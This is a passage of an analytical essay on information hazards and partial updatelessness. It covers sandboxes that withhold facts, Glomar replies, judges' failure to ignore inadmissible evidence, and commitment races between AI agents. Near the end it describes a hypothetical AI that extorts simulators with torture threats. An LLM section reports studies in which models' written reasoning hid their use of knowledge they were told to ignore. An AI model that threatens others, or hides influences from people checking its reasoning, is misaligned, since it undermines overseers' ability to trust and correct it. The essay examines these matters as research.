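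Both economists also assume that silence has no innocent explanation. Grossman's seller can prove his quality at no cost. If statements about quality are too expensive to make or check, and sellers can't signal quality any other way, good and bad products sell at the same price. Milgrom's buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. If the buyer weren't sure that the salesman had any data, the salesman might be silent only because he had none.

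Milgrom considers another innocent explanation, that the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, up to that limit, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest he has heard. Similarly, a designer could let the sandbox return at most three facts for each decision. A missing fact might then be a hazard, or it might just have ranked below the three returned.

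### How much it costs to hide a hazard

An invented example shows the price of making silence ambiguous. Suppose that the main agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the answer to some question is a hazard. The sandbox always withholds a hazard, and it withholds a harmless answer with probability q. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a hazard given silence is

P(hazard | silence) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9q)

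| Chance of withholding a harmless answer (q) | Chance of a hazard, given silence | Harmless answers the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | All |
| 0.1 | 53% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | None |

Silence leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged only if q is 1, in which case the sandbox never answers. The more often the sandbox returns harmless answers, the more strongly its silence suggests that an answer is harmful.

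A mathematical result about whistleblowers has the same form. An auditor who inspects a firm because an employee reported it may expose the employee, because the firm sees that it was picked. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) requires that no single report change the probability of any observable pattern of audits by more than a small amount δ. An obvious method is to randomise the choice of firm so that a report only sometimes affects it. The paper proves that this method can never beat picking firms entirely at random by more than δ, however long the audits go on. In the sandbox example, silence is certain after a hazard and has probability q otherwise, a difference of 1 − q. If the designer wants that difference to be at most 5 percentage points, the sandbox can return at most 5 percent of harmless answers.

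The agent may not need as much protection as that. Silence matters only if it changes the agent's action, and a small change in beliefs often won't. In the mugging, the agent begins with a 50 percent chance that the digit is even. If the sandbox always withholds "even" and withholds "odd" with probability q, silence raises this chance to 1/(1 + q). Authorising the payment loses the agent $100 if the digit is even and gains it $1000 if the digit is odd, so it will keep authorising the payment as long as the chance of "even" is below 10 in 11. The sandbox therefore needs to withhold "odd" only slightly more than one time in ten. It would have to withhold more if the prize were smaller or the fact tempted the agent more strongly.

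Some silences lose no useful information, because many lines of thought end without a useful conclusion anyway. If half of the harmless questions that an agent raises come to nothing, silence in the example above leaves only an 18 percent chance of a hazard, even if the sandbox never deliberately withholds a harmless fact. This doesn't help with a digit of pi, because the calculation always produces an answer.

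Random withholding also fails if the agent can ask again. Suppose q is 0.5 and the sandbox makes a fresh random choice each time. After five silences in a row, the chance of a hazard has risen from 10 percent to 78 percent, and after ten it is 99 percent. The sandbox has to choose once for each question, stick to that choice, and recognise the same question in different words.

### Neither confirm nor deny

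US government agencies have a policy of uniform silence for some requests. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency must release records that a member of the public requests, unless one of nine exemptions applies. In the 1970s a journalist asked the CIA about a secret project involving the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship for retrieving a sunken submarine. The project's existence was classified, so the CIA could not admit to withholding records about it. According to the Office of Government Information Services (2024), the CIA replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny the existence of the information requested", and added that any such information would be classified. People have called this a Glomar reply ever since.

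A Glomar reply protects a secret only if agencies also give it when they have nothing to hide. If an agency told some people that it had no records on them and gave everyone else a Glomar reply, everyone else would know that it had a file. The USPS handbook for records custodians helps prevent this by not requiring custodians to search for records before giving a Glomar reply. A custodian can then answer without knowing whether any records exist, so the reply depends on the subject of the request, which the person asking already knows.

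Courts have accepted the practice. In one recent case, six agencies gave Glomar replies, arguing that whether the records existed was itself protected. The D.C. Circuit (2025) upheld all six replies under the exemption for classified national security material.

People lose out when they ask about something harmless and get no answer. The Reporters Committee, a press-freedom organisation, asked agencies how often they gave such replies. The National Security Agency (NSA) had given more than 2,700 in five fiscal years, just over half of all those identified, and the Air Force's Office of Special Investigations had given 608. The true total is higher, since the CIA and the FBI had either refused the request or not yet given a final response. Nobody outside the agencies can tell how many of these replies concealed an actual record, because the replies are meant to hide whether one exists.

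Even a Glomar reply can reveal too much. According to the Department of Justice, someone who suspects that he is under criminal investigation might request his own file to find out. If the agency said that it had records but was withholding them, it would confirm his suspicion. A Glomar reply might alarm him too, particularly if an innocent person would normally be told that there were no records. In 1986 Congress therefore created exclusions, which let agencies treat a few narrow kinds of law-enforcement record as if the Act did not cover them. The agency can then reply as it would if those records did not exist.

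A sandbox's replies to hazards and dead ends must also be indistinguishable. If it returns an error message for a hazard and an empty result for a dead end, or takes noticeably longer over one, the agent can tell the two apart no matter how often the sandbox withholds harmless answers.

### Predicting the whole system

Even when the sandbox's silence reveals nothing, the fact is hidden only from the main agent. The sandbox still has it and is part of the system that other people are trying to predict. If the sandbox's output varies with the fact, so does the agent's behaviour, and an opponent can exploit this whichever component is responsible.

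In a footnote to an essay on agents that respond to some facts and not others, Soto described filters at two extremes. One is a crude rule that rejects any information containing the word "Dare", another name for going straight in the game of Chicken. The other runs a full copy of the agent's reasoning on each piece of information. Soto warned that this copy might set off many hazards just by noticing them, even if it didn't pass them on.

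Chicken shows how this could happen. Suppose the sandbox is a full copy of an updateful driver, and it discovers that the other driver has committed to going straight. Swerving now loses 1 and crashing loses 10, so the copy concludes that the main agent urgently needs to know. It returns the fact and the agent swerves, but the harm was done once the copy started to reason about the commitment. The other driver can work out beforehand that the copy will return the fact, which is why they benefit from committing.

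A strict ban on mentioning the commitment may not be enough. The copy still chooses which other facts to return, and knowing about the commitment gives it a reason to choose ones that will make the main agent swerve. It could truthfully report how badly drivers are injured in head-on collisions. Each fact is harmless on its own, but the copy's choice of facts depends on the commitment, so the main agent's behaviour does too.

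The keyword filter has none of this intelligence. It would block a weather report for Dare County in North Carolina, and it would let through the news that the other driver has thrown her steering wheel out of the window. An opponent who knew the rule could word a threat to get past it. But anyone who inspects the filter, including its designer, can work out in advance exactly what it will do.

A filter's predictability matters when an agent gains by having others know what it will ignore, as player 2 does in Liu's game. If a simple filter keeps everything about the state from her, player 1 can check it and rely on her playing Left. If the filter is a full reasoner as complicated as she is, he may be unable to tell what it will let through, and he will protect himself as if she knew the state. The designer has a similar problem, because it is hard to foresee a copy's decisions when committing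 to abide by them. A better filter is therefore usually less predictable and more likely to react to the hazard itself.

### What a working sandbox would need

A working sandbox must decide what to withhold without using the fact in question, and the main agent must learn nothing from the sandbox's silence, or at least too little to change what the agent does. Computer scientists have designed systems that meet both conditions for databases that answer statistical questions while keeping individual entries private. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, warns that refusing to answer can itself reveal sensitive data.

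Suppose a database holds one number for each of three people and has already disclosed that the numbers add up to 15. Someone then asks for the largest number. If the answer is 5, all three numbers must be 5, so answering would expose everyone. A larger answer would not reveal any one person's number. A database that refuses only when the true answer would expose someone will therefore refuse only when the answer is 5, so the refusal also reveals everyone's number.

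The remedy is to base the decision to refuse only on the questions and the earlier answers. If the total is 15, the largest number could be 5, so the database refuses to reveal the largest number, whatever it is. The person asking could have predicted the refusal, so they learn nothing from it. The drawback is that the database also refuses when the true answer would have been safe.

A sandbox can work the same way if, before calculating an answer, it uses the agent's prior to judge whether knowing that answer would help or harm the agent. It calculates and returns the parity of the digit when the quiz-show host asks for it, because the agent's prior implies that knowing it would help. If the mugger is waiting, the prior implies harm, so the sandbox returns nothing and doesn't need to calculate the digit. The designer does not have to list these situations beforehand, as long as the sandbox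 can make the same judgement in new ones.

How well the rule works still depends on the agent's prior. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto wrote that there is no universal rule, independent of an agent's beliefs, for when its actions should depend on a fact. Two agents with different priors may build sandboxes that withhold different facts, and so fail to coordinate.

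Screening questions also fails if the sandbox finds the digit's parity by accident while working on another mathematical problem, because it is then too late to decide whether to calculate it. To avoid revealing the parity by what it leaves out, the sandbox must finish the other problem and return exactly what it would have returned without the discovery, which requires an ignore flag of its own.

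## Judges told to disregard evidence they have seen

A judge trying a case without a jury sometimes has to disregard evidence she has already seen, as an ignore flag would make a program do. Suppose the defence objects that the police obtained a confession illegally. The judge reads the confession to rule on the objection. If she upholds the objection, she must decide whether the defendant is guilty as if she had never read the confession.

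American courts generally assume that judges can disregard evidence they have seen. In 1981 the US Supreme Court wrote that judges routinely hear inadmissible evidence "that they are presumed to ignore". But in 1932 Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, described asking jurors to do this as asking for a "mental gymnastic" beyond anybody's powers. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), collected opinions on both sides and then ran experiments on 265 judges.

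### Why courts exclude true evidence

Some rules of evidence exclude relevant information because it is likely to mislead. A jury that hears about a plaintiff's old fraud conviction, for example, may award him less than his injury deserves. The rules that deal with information hazards instead exclude information that would make the verdict more accurate, because using it would change how people behave outside the courtroom.

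The best-known case is illegally obtained evidence. Police officers who want convictions gain from searching homes without good grounds if courts convict on what they find, but not if courts ignore it. The Supreme Court gave this reason in 1960, when it said the purpose of excluding such evidence was to remove the incentive to disregard the Constitution.

But by the time of the trial, ignoring the evidence can't undo the search, and it may set a guilty person free. The judge is in much the same position as the agent in counterfactual mugging once the coin has landed heads. She has slightly more reason than the agent to stick to the policy, because her verdict may influence what the police do next time. But one verdict has little influence, and the risk of freeing a guilty defendant is immediate.

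Courts exclude conversations between clients and lawyers, and offers made in settlement talks, for the same reason. Clients would tell their lawyers less if courts could use what they said, and the parties to a lawsuit would negotiate less openly if their offers could count against them at trial. In all these cases, the benefit depends on whether the excluded evidence affects the verdict. If a judge formally excludes a confession but is more likely to convict because she has read it, the police still gain by extracting it.

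### What the judges did

Wistrich and colleagues recruited sitting judges at five judicial education conferences and gave them written cases to decide. For each case, a control group read only the admissible evidence, while a second group also read inadmissible information. In most of the cases, the second group first ruled on whether to admit the information, and the researchers compared the judges who excluded it with the control group. In the case about settlement talks, the researchers instead reminded the second group that the talks were inadmissible.

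| Information the judges had to ignore | Decision | Judges who had not seen it | Judges who had seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Plaintiff's demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's damaging admission to his lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
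| Sexual history of the alleged victim | Convicted of sexual assault | 49% | 20% |
| Plaintiff's old fraud conviction | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts the government had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| Drugs and a gun found in a search | Found good grounds for the search | 24% | 28% |
| Confession after police refused to call a lawyer | Convicted of robbery | 18% | 21% |

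A judge's ruling to exclude evidence may have little effect on how that judge decides the case. In the case about the lawyer, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer credit, but on a tape he told his business lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for one. Seven of the 24 judges who ruled the tape privileged and excluded it found for the consultant, as did three of the 12 who admitted it. These proportions are almost the same, although the groups are small.

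In the sentencing case, a drug offender had cooperated with prosecutors, who promised not to use what he told them against him. The prosecutors then asked for a longer sentence because he had revealed that a 15-year-old tried out the drugs he helped to make. Thirteen of the 15 judges who learned this refused the request, but only six of those 13 gave the minimum sentence of 78 months. In the control group, every judge gave the minimum except one who went below it, and the researchers left that judge out.

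The evidence that the old fraud conviction influenced the judges is weaker, since a difference of that size could more easily be due to chance. The researchers found no significant effect in the last two cases in the table. These experiments had about a nine in ten chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, but at best about a one in four chance of detecting one of 10 points. So the judges may have ignored the search results and the confession completely, or may have been moderately influenced by them.

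The judges who excluded evidence may also have differed from the rest to begin with, but in the sexual assault case this probably makes the effect look smaller than it was. Judges inclined to acquit had more reason to admit the defence's evidence, so those who excluded it should have been more inclined to convict than the average judge, yet only a fifth of them convicted.

### Unable to ignore, or unwilling

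Wistrich and colleagues think the judges were more likely unable than unwilling to ignore what they knew. A judge who has heard a plaintiff admit that he has no case may be unwilling to ignore it because he thinks it unjust to let the plaintiff win. But they point to the settlement case, where it is hard to see why a judge would think justice required a larger award just because the plaintiff had demanded more.

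The two explanations correspond to different faults in an agent. If judges can't ignore a fact, their equivalent of the ignore flag is broken. If they choose not to, the flag may work, but they leave it off because of what they now know, which is the failure Soto described.

It is also unclear why the judges did better with the search and the confession. Both cases involved constitutional rights, but Wistrich and colleagues doubt that judges take these more seriously than the confidentiality of legal advice. They suggest that judges may be better at ignoring information when a higher court is likely to review the decision. For searches, judges may also rely on rules of thumb, such as never accepting a police officer's vague claim to have smelled drugs. A judge who follows such a rule will give the same answer whatever the search turned up.

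In the confession case, the judges may have noticed that the confession was influencing them and compensated by demanding stronger proof. People can overcorrect when they do this. In some experiments, mock jurors who heard inadmissible evidence and were told to disregard it favoured the party that had asked for the instruction more than those who never heard the evidence did. The evidence still affected them, but in the opposite direction. If judges overcorrected in this way, police would have a reason to avoid illegal searches, but a guilty defendant would gain from an illegally obtained confession.

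People can exploit a judge who fails to ignore a fact. In the experiment, a demand for $10 million raised the average award by about $1.4 million. A plaintiff's lawyer who knows this has a reason to make an enormous demand in front of the judge who will later set the damages, even if the case has no chance of settling.

All these cases were hypothetical, and judges may behave differently in real ones. They would know far more about a real case, which might weaken the effect of any one fact. But acquitting a hypothetical robber is easier than acquitting a real one, so the result for the confession may overstate how well judges can disregard one.

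### Jurors, and whether ignoring is easy

Researchers have run many more experiments on jurors. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (2006), by Steblay and colleagues, combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with a total of 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and an instruction to ignore it did not effectively remove its influence. Jurors may comply better if the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible, although the results of individual studies conflict. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* points out that appeals courts still repeatedly treat such instructions as enough to protect a defendant's rights.

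Legal training may not help people much in disregarding inadmissible evidence. Wistrich and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which judges and members of the public read about an injury case. Both groups learned that the defendant had taken safety measures after the accident, and that a judge had ruled this evidence inadmissible. The evidence influenced both groups about equally.

So people can find it hard to ignore a fact even when they know which fact to ignore. The judges knew what they had to disregard, and most of them had made the ruling themselves. Wistrich and colleagues conclude from the research that people are more likely to succeed if they don't need the information to reach a sound decision, if it isn't vivid or upsetting, and if they aren't busy with other mental work. Having a reason to doubt the information matters most, but this is little help with information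 hazards, which are true.

### Keeping the fact from whoever decides

Since people can't reliably ignore what they know, courts often keep the information from the person who will decide. In a jury trial, the judge can hear an argument about disputed evidence while the jury is out of the room, and the jurors then hear only what she admits. This is a sandbox made of people. (Jurors who have to leave the room may guess at what they are missing, just as an agent can learn from a sandbox's silence.)

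Wistrich and colleagues recommend a similar division for trials without a jury. One judge would handle settlement talks and disputes over evidence, and another would decide the case. Some federal courts already divide the work this way between magistrate judges and district judges. A court with only one type of judge could assign two to each case and have them swap roles in the next. One judge in the experiments, asked to decide the case about the producer credit after hearing the tape, drew an extra box on the questionnaire, labelled it "recuse self" and ticked it.

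Filter teams, which sort seized documents for prosecutors, serve the same purpose. Their members are government lawyers and agents who are not working on the case, and who search the documents for privileged communications.

In June 2019 federal agents searched a Baltimore law firm while investigating one of its lawyers and one of his clients. The firm asked a court to stop a filter team from going through its files, and the court refused. In October the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed that decision, mainly because courts must decide whether a document is privileged, and the arrangement had left this largely to the prosecutors' own colleagues. Those colleagues might make mistakes and had an interest in the investigation, and some team members who were not lawyers could even classify documents as unprivileged.

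The appeals court also objected that a magistrate judge had approved the team before the search, without knowing what the agents would seize and after hearing only from the government. Most of the emails the agents took had nothing to do with the client under investigation. Some concerned other clients whom the same US Attorney's Office was investigating or prosecuting.

The worry about divided loyalties may not apply to a software sandbox, which need not have colleagues to help, but the objection about timing does. Like the magistrate judge, a designer who sets the sandbox's rules in advance may approve a rule that turns out not to suit the facts that later arise.

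### Whether software would do better

The results for judges don't show that an ignore flag would fail in software, because a programmer can often rerun a program without the fact it should ignore, while a judge can't erase a confession from her memory. If a program calculates damages from a list of inputs, and the programmer leaves the settlement demand and everything derived from it off the list, the award can't depend on the demand. But deciding what to ignore is easier for judges, because legislators and higher courts have already decided most of it for them. An agent with an ignore flag may have to work this out for itself.

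Language models are a less certain case. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested models that grade other texts. They had GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, score a summary out of 5, sometimes after showing it a low score supposedly from an earlier grader. They chose the earlier scores without regard to the summary's quality, but seeing a low one reduced the model's average score from 4.25 to 3.82. When they told the model to disregard earlier scores, its average still fell by about as much, from 4.50 to 4.04. However, its scores no longer rose with the earlier score, so it was still responding to the presence of an earlier score but not to its value. The prompt with the earlier score also described the summary as a revision, which may explain part of the drop. The instruction worked better when the model judged whether marketing messages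 broke the rules. A wrong label from an earlier check reduced its accuracy from 76 percent to 68 percent, but with the instruction its accuracy was 74 percent whether or not it saw the label. Even then, it switched to the wrong label in seven of the 163 cases that it had judged correctly without one.

As Kapetanovic and colleagues note, the direct way to prevent this is to leave the irrelevant information out of the prompt. That isn't possible if the model learned the information during training. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to forecast events using only what people knew before January 2023. Some of the events took place before the models' training data ended, so the models had probably read about the outcomes, and the rest took place later. Without this instruction, the models did much better on the earlier events, and the instruction closed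 only 48 percent of the gap.

The later events might have been harder to predict, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, had an average squared error of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, had an error of 0.204, although the two models did about equally well on events that neither's training data covered.

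Li and colleagues also checked the reasoning that the models wrote before giving their forecasts. About 98 percent of it contained no reference to anything after the cutoff, yet the forecasts still benefited from what the models had learned about later events. Someone who needed to know whether a model was ignoring a fact, as player 1 does in Liu's game, could not have found out by reading its reasoning.

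## Rules that exclude facts by situation or subject

The judges who coped well with the illegal search may have followed rules of thumb that gave the same answer whatever the police had found. A designer could build a whole agent this way by deciding beforehand which facts may affect its decisions. Nobody would then have to inspect a fact to decide whether the agent should use it, so the regress over flags would never start. But the designer still has to choose from a great many possible rules.

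### The lattice of possible designs

Two days after *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto published a second post, *The lattice of partial updatelessness*, which lays out the possible choices of which facts to ignore. An agent can commit to ignoring any set of facts, and each set gives a different design. Three facts, p, q and r, give eight designs. The agent at the bottom of the lattice ignores nothing. Above it are three agents that ignore one fact each, then three that ignore two (p and q, p and r, or q and r). The agent at the top ignores all three and does the same thing whatever happens.

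In a diagram of these designs, a line runs up from one design to another when the second ignores everything the first does and one more fact. Lines run up from the agent that ignores only p to the one that ignores p and q and to the one that ignores p and r, but not to the one that ignores q and r. Each step up makes the agent less responsive. The agent that ignores only p and the agent that ignores only q can't be ranked, since each responds to a fact that the other ignores. They do have a nearest design above them both (ignore p and q) and a nearest one below (ignore nothing). Mathematicians call an ordering a lattice when every pair has both. Because some designs can't be ranked against each other, a designer can't choose how updateless to make an agent by picking a point on a single scale.

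Soto calls the agent at the top completely updateless. An agent that follows the policy that looked best from its prior is not necessarily at the top, because that policy may respond to some of the facts.

The eight designs are all different only if the facts are independent. Suppose p is the parity of the trillionth digit of pi, q is the parity of the next digit, and r is whether the two digits add up to an even number. Any two of these reveal the third, so an agent that ignores p but responds to q and r is responding to p as well. That leaves only five designs: respond to nothing, to just one of the three, or to everything. Soto wasn't sure that anyone could divide a realistic agent's knowledge into independent pieces, and expected the pieces to look strange if someone did.

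A commenter pointed out that an agent could also respond to a fact with some fixed probability, or respond only if at least three out of five facts are true. The second rule fits into the lattice if "at least three of the five are true" is itself counted as a fact. Soto agreed that he had left randomisation out.

Each extra fact doubles the number of designs, so ten facts allow 1,024. If there is no limit to the facts an agent might learn, a designer can still describe some designs with a list, such as "ignore these four facts" or "respond only to these four". Any other design needs a program that takes a fact and returns "use" or "ignore". Programs are finite strings of symbols, so in principle someone could number them all, but there are too many sets of facts to number. Most sets therefore have no program that picks them out, and nobody can build the corresponding agents.

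A real agent couldn't work from a complete list anyway, because it doesn't know all the facts it might learn. It has never considered some statements, and sometimes considering a statement is enough to see that it is true. For example, someone who writes "2 + 2 = 4" on a list of sums to remain ignorant of already knows that sum. So the agent has to adopt a sorting program while knowing how it will treat only some facts. Soto thought this was normal. People choose a way of deliberating for its general features, and if they knew exactly where it would lead, they wouldn't need to deliberate.

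The agent could study the program before adopting it, but it would learn new facts along the way. Suppose the program excludes anything that reveals what the other driver in Chicken will do, and the agent wonders whether this covers the weather forecast. To find out, it has to ask whether the other driver's choice depends on the weather, and in doing so it learns about the other driver. At every step it must either study the program further or commit to it. If it commits early, it may adopt a program that it would have rejected after more study.

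Soto doubted that refining this formal picture would help anyone choose a design. He thought it more useful to look for rough rules for identifying facts that are safe to learn. People have proposed several, which exclude facts based on the agent's situation, how it learned them, or what they are about.

### Using a fact only in listed situations

If an agent knows that the parity of the trillionth digit of pi will be useful only in a quiz show, it can commit to calculating the digit when the host asks, giving the answer and immediately forgetting it. As Soto noted, this preserves the benefits of ignorance in every other situation. If the agent knows instead that ignorance will help only in one particular mugging, it can commit to paying in that mugging, then calculate the digit and use it in any other situation.

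Both versions work perfectly if the list is complete. If it isn't, they fail in opposite directions. Suppose the agent meets a situation that nobody listed, which is either another quiz with a $200 prize or another mugging, in which it must authorise or refuse the payment before the mugger announces the parity. The agent expects the following amounts:

| Unlisted situation | Use the digit only in the listed quiz | Use the digit except in the listed mugging |
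|---|---|---|
| Another quiz | $100 | $200 |
| Another mugging | $450 | $0 |

Use-and-forget is better if an unlisted situation has more than a 2 in 11 chance (about 18 percent) of being a mugging. But the agent failed to foresee these situations, so it has little basis for estimating that chance.

Forgetting, like a sandbox, has the advantage over an ignore flag that it requires no self-control. In an unlisted mugging, the forgetful agent authorises the payment willingly and doesn't calculate the digit, because it can see that calculating it would lose it money. But it has to repeat the calculation for every quiz, which is a lot of work for the trillionth digit of pi. It also has to recognise which situation it is in. If the quiz-show host is also the mugger, she can propose her bet after the agent has calculated the digit and before it has forgotten it.

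The main difficulty is compiling the list. Soto observed that an agent usually doesn't know which situations it will face, which facts it will be able to learn, or how a given fact would help. The rule also requires a decision for each combination of fact and situation, so a thousand of each would require a million decisions. The rule suits an agent with a narrow job, such as the program that calculates damages from a fixed list of inputs.

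### Responding to calculations but not to observations

A commenter on Soto's first post proposed a rule that needs no list: the agent updates on everything it works out by thinking but stays updateless about everything it observes. If the mugger tosses a coin, the agent pays on heads. If she uses a digit of pi and the agent has calculated that the digit is even, the agent refuses to pay.

The commenter thought this was the natural place to draw the line. An agent that always acts on its conclusions never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so commitment races should come to a reasonable end. The agent can also still cooperate in the problems like Newcomb's that are common in the real world. The commenter accepted that the agent would lose in the mugging with a digit of pi, but saw no reason for such situations to come up often. If they did, the agent could make special arrangements,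 such as building a second agent that would pay. The alternative was to be updateless about logic, and the mess this creates horrified the commenter.

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) examines part of that mess. An agent that is updateless only about observations can choose a simple policy at the start, such as "pay on heads", that its later selves can follow without thinking. Planning ahead becomes hard just at the proposed line between observations and mathematics, because the agent's later selves will also know more mathematics than it does. It can't write down a response to each thing they might prove, so it has to hand control to a more powerful program that it doesn't understand.

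The claim that the agent never has a reason to avoid thinking is too strong, because the agent still does better not to calculate a digit that it expects the mugger to use. The special arrangements also restart the commitment race, because an agent that can build a second agent to ignore its later conclusions can do so in Chicken before it has thought about the other driver. Soto made the related point that the agent would have to choose its arrangements before it had thought much about anything, so it might choose bad ones.

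Soto's first objection to the line was that calculating and observing are not sharply distinct. He cited the philosopher W. V. Quine's 1951 argument that there is no clean division between statements that are true by virtue of meaning and statements that depend on how the world is. The commenter replied that a designer doesn't need a clean division. Given a prior over possible worlds and a channel through which observations arrive, the designer can make the agent updateless about whatever comes through the channel and updateful about whatever it calculates internally. Another commenter defended the distinction by arguing that several consistent worlds are possible before an observation, while a mathematical question has only one possible answer, which an agent with unlimited computing power would already know.

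Soto allowed that the philosophical problem might make no practical difference. The definition by channel seems precise enough to program, but it makes the agent treat the same fact differently depending on how it arrived, which has nothing to do with whether responding to the fact does harm. If the agent reads on a website that the digit is even, that counts as an observation, and the agent pays the mugger. If it calculates the digit itself, it refuses. If it uses a calculator, its choice depends on whether the designer counted the calculator as part of the agent.

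Soto worried more about the second objection, that other agents may not follow the same rule. If he were sure that they all would and had reliable ways to deter exploitation, he would follow it too. He thought it possible that advanced AIs would settle on never exploiting one another's calculations, but not very likely, because they might start with very different priors and make commitments before their beliefs had converged. They also could not simply agree to use the correct decision theory, since they might disagree about which one that is. The commenter asked why it would matter if a few agents were updateless about logic, and wanted a bargaining example in which this is useful, but the written exchange ended without one.

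StrivingForLegibility's discussion of Chicken provides what the commenter asked for. Suppose Alice and Bob each write a program to drive for them, and each program can read the other. If Alice's program swerves whenever it works out that Bob's will go straight, Bob does best to write a program that always goes straight and makes this as easy as possible to work out. Alice's program responds to its calculation, as the rule requires, so she never crashes but always gives way. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people like Bob she will meet, so a designer has to know this before choosing the rule.

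Under the rule, the agent's prior alone also determines how it treats observations. An agent whose prior rules out a biased coin cannot conclude that the coin is biased, however freely it responds to its own calculations.

### Postponing thought about opponents

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the original post on commitment races, suggested excluding a subject temporarily. He considered an agent that runs a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. At some point the agent uses these probabilities to decide how to modify itself and what to commit to. Its commitments may be foolish if it makes them too soon, but if it waits too long, it will learn about agents that committed earlier because they expected it to find out and give way.

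His remedy, which he called "infohazard management", is for the agent to bind itself to keep thinking but to put off thinking about what potentially hostile agents might do. It first studies commitment races and cooperation in general, then adopts a bargaining strategy with good properties, and only then considers its opponents. Kokotajlo hoped this would mostly work if agents are clever enough to adopt the rule before they accidentally learn too much about one another. He offered it as one tool among several and still regarded commitment races as a serious problem.

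The rule requires the agent to recognise a dangerous thought before finishing it. This is difficult because, as Soto warned, even the basic incentives in a game are evidence about how others will play. An agent that studies Chicken in general has learned something about every opponent it will meet. If the designer also bans this general study, the agent will have to choose a bargaining strategy without knowing what bargaining is like. Banning only thoughts about particular opponents lets the agent choose more sensibly, but it may learn enough in the process to start giving way.

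In April 2025, a LessWrong post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), defended a version of this narrower ban for agents that may never meet. Chan (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, describes acausal interactions as those in which agents influence each other without communicating or taking any other causal action. For example, one agent might simulate another and act on what it finds.

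The post describes a future civilisation that simulates alternative versions of its history. In one simulation it finds an AI that wants only to make paperclips and threatens to torture anyone who simulates it but doesn't make paperclips. The civilisation checks the AI's code, sees that the threat is genuine and gives in. It should have bound itself to refuse all threats before it ran any simulations, because the AI would then have had nothing to gain by threatening it.

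According to the post, agents in a commitment race don't have to commit in a hurry, though the apparent need to do so is part of why these races seem dangerous. An agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it simulates the others to read their commitments and before its own reasoning becomes too elaborate for them to simulate.

Two agents that commit blindly may still make incompatible demands. The post answers this with an example in which each agent decides how much of a pie to claim before it learns the other's claim. If each claims 49 percent, they don't conflict. If each claims 51 percent, each destroys whatever the other has above 49 percent, plus another half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own falls short of 51. Both shares fall to 49, then to 48 and 47.5, and settle at 47.

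The further penalty is meant to deter greed. Without it, someone who claims 70 percent against a rival claiming 51 ends up with 49 percent, the most they could have had by claiming less. They lose nothing by claiming 70, and they might meet a rival who claims only 30. The further penalty takes at least another 10.5 points from them.

The same rule gives a result for any claim. If both sides claim d percent, and d is at least 50, each keeps x percent, where

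x = (100 − d) − ½(d − x)

which simplifies to x = 200 − 3d.

| Each side claims | Each side keeps | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |

A small overlap does little damage, but each side loses three points for every extra point that both claim, so the outcome depends heavily on how well the claims match. According to the post, they should match closely because superintelligences will understand each other's biases and allow for them. But working out an opponent's biases requires thinking about the opponent, which the agent was supposed to put off.

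Claims could also match without either side thinking about the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "equilibrium"*, a piece on bargaining between AIs, considers two agents that decide by sufficiently similar procedures. Each might then think its own choice determines the other's, even though they never communicate, and so would have no reason to claim more than half. But *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that there is no strong reason to expect AIs' bargaining procedures to become similar enough for this.

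By 13 April, the author had become less confident in the April 2025 post's solution and added a note giving it a 75 percent chance of working. The solution depends on both sides being able to think clearly about what to commit to without accidentally imagining each other accurately enough to become open to each other's threats. By 16 April, the author had found a potentially fatal flaw. The author now thought that if the solution worked at all, it was because the penalties keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster, not because an agent can easily avoid outside influence by not simulating anyone.

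The flaw concerns agents that have turned themselves into what the post calls rocks with ultimatums, which are so simple that anyone who thinks about them at all can see they will never bargain. The original argument was that no powerful agent could become a convincing rock before the others had made their own commitments. But an agent that commits to refusing all threats could add an exception for any rock that became one before realising the agent would yield to it. In Chicken, the exception saves the agent 9 whenever it meets such a rock, because it swerves instead of crashing. The exception also doesn't encourage anyone to become a rock, since it excludes everyone who knew about it. Every agent therefore seems to gain by adding it. But if they all do, becoming a rock without knowing about the exception is a winning move, and the race may resume.

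Another commenter had argued that refusing a rock is still worthwhile because it punishes the earlier decision to become one. If many rocks were once agents that chose to become rocks and hid their origins, others will learn to suspect and refuse every rock, and agents will no longer benefit from becoming one.

The author thought this might be right. It works only if the prospect of refusal deters an agent too simple to simulate the ones that would refuse it. The author suggested that a complex mind may decide using simpler algorithms, which a simpler mind can imagine. But if agents can form accurate ideas of each other so easily, they will often do so without simulation, so a rule against simulating opponents will not keep them ignorant.

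## Fixing every response in advance, tested in the game of Chicken

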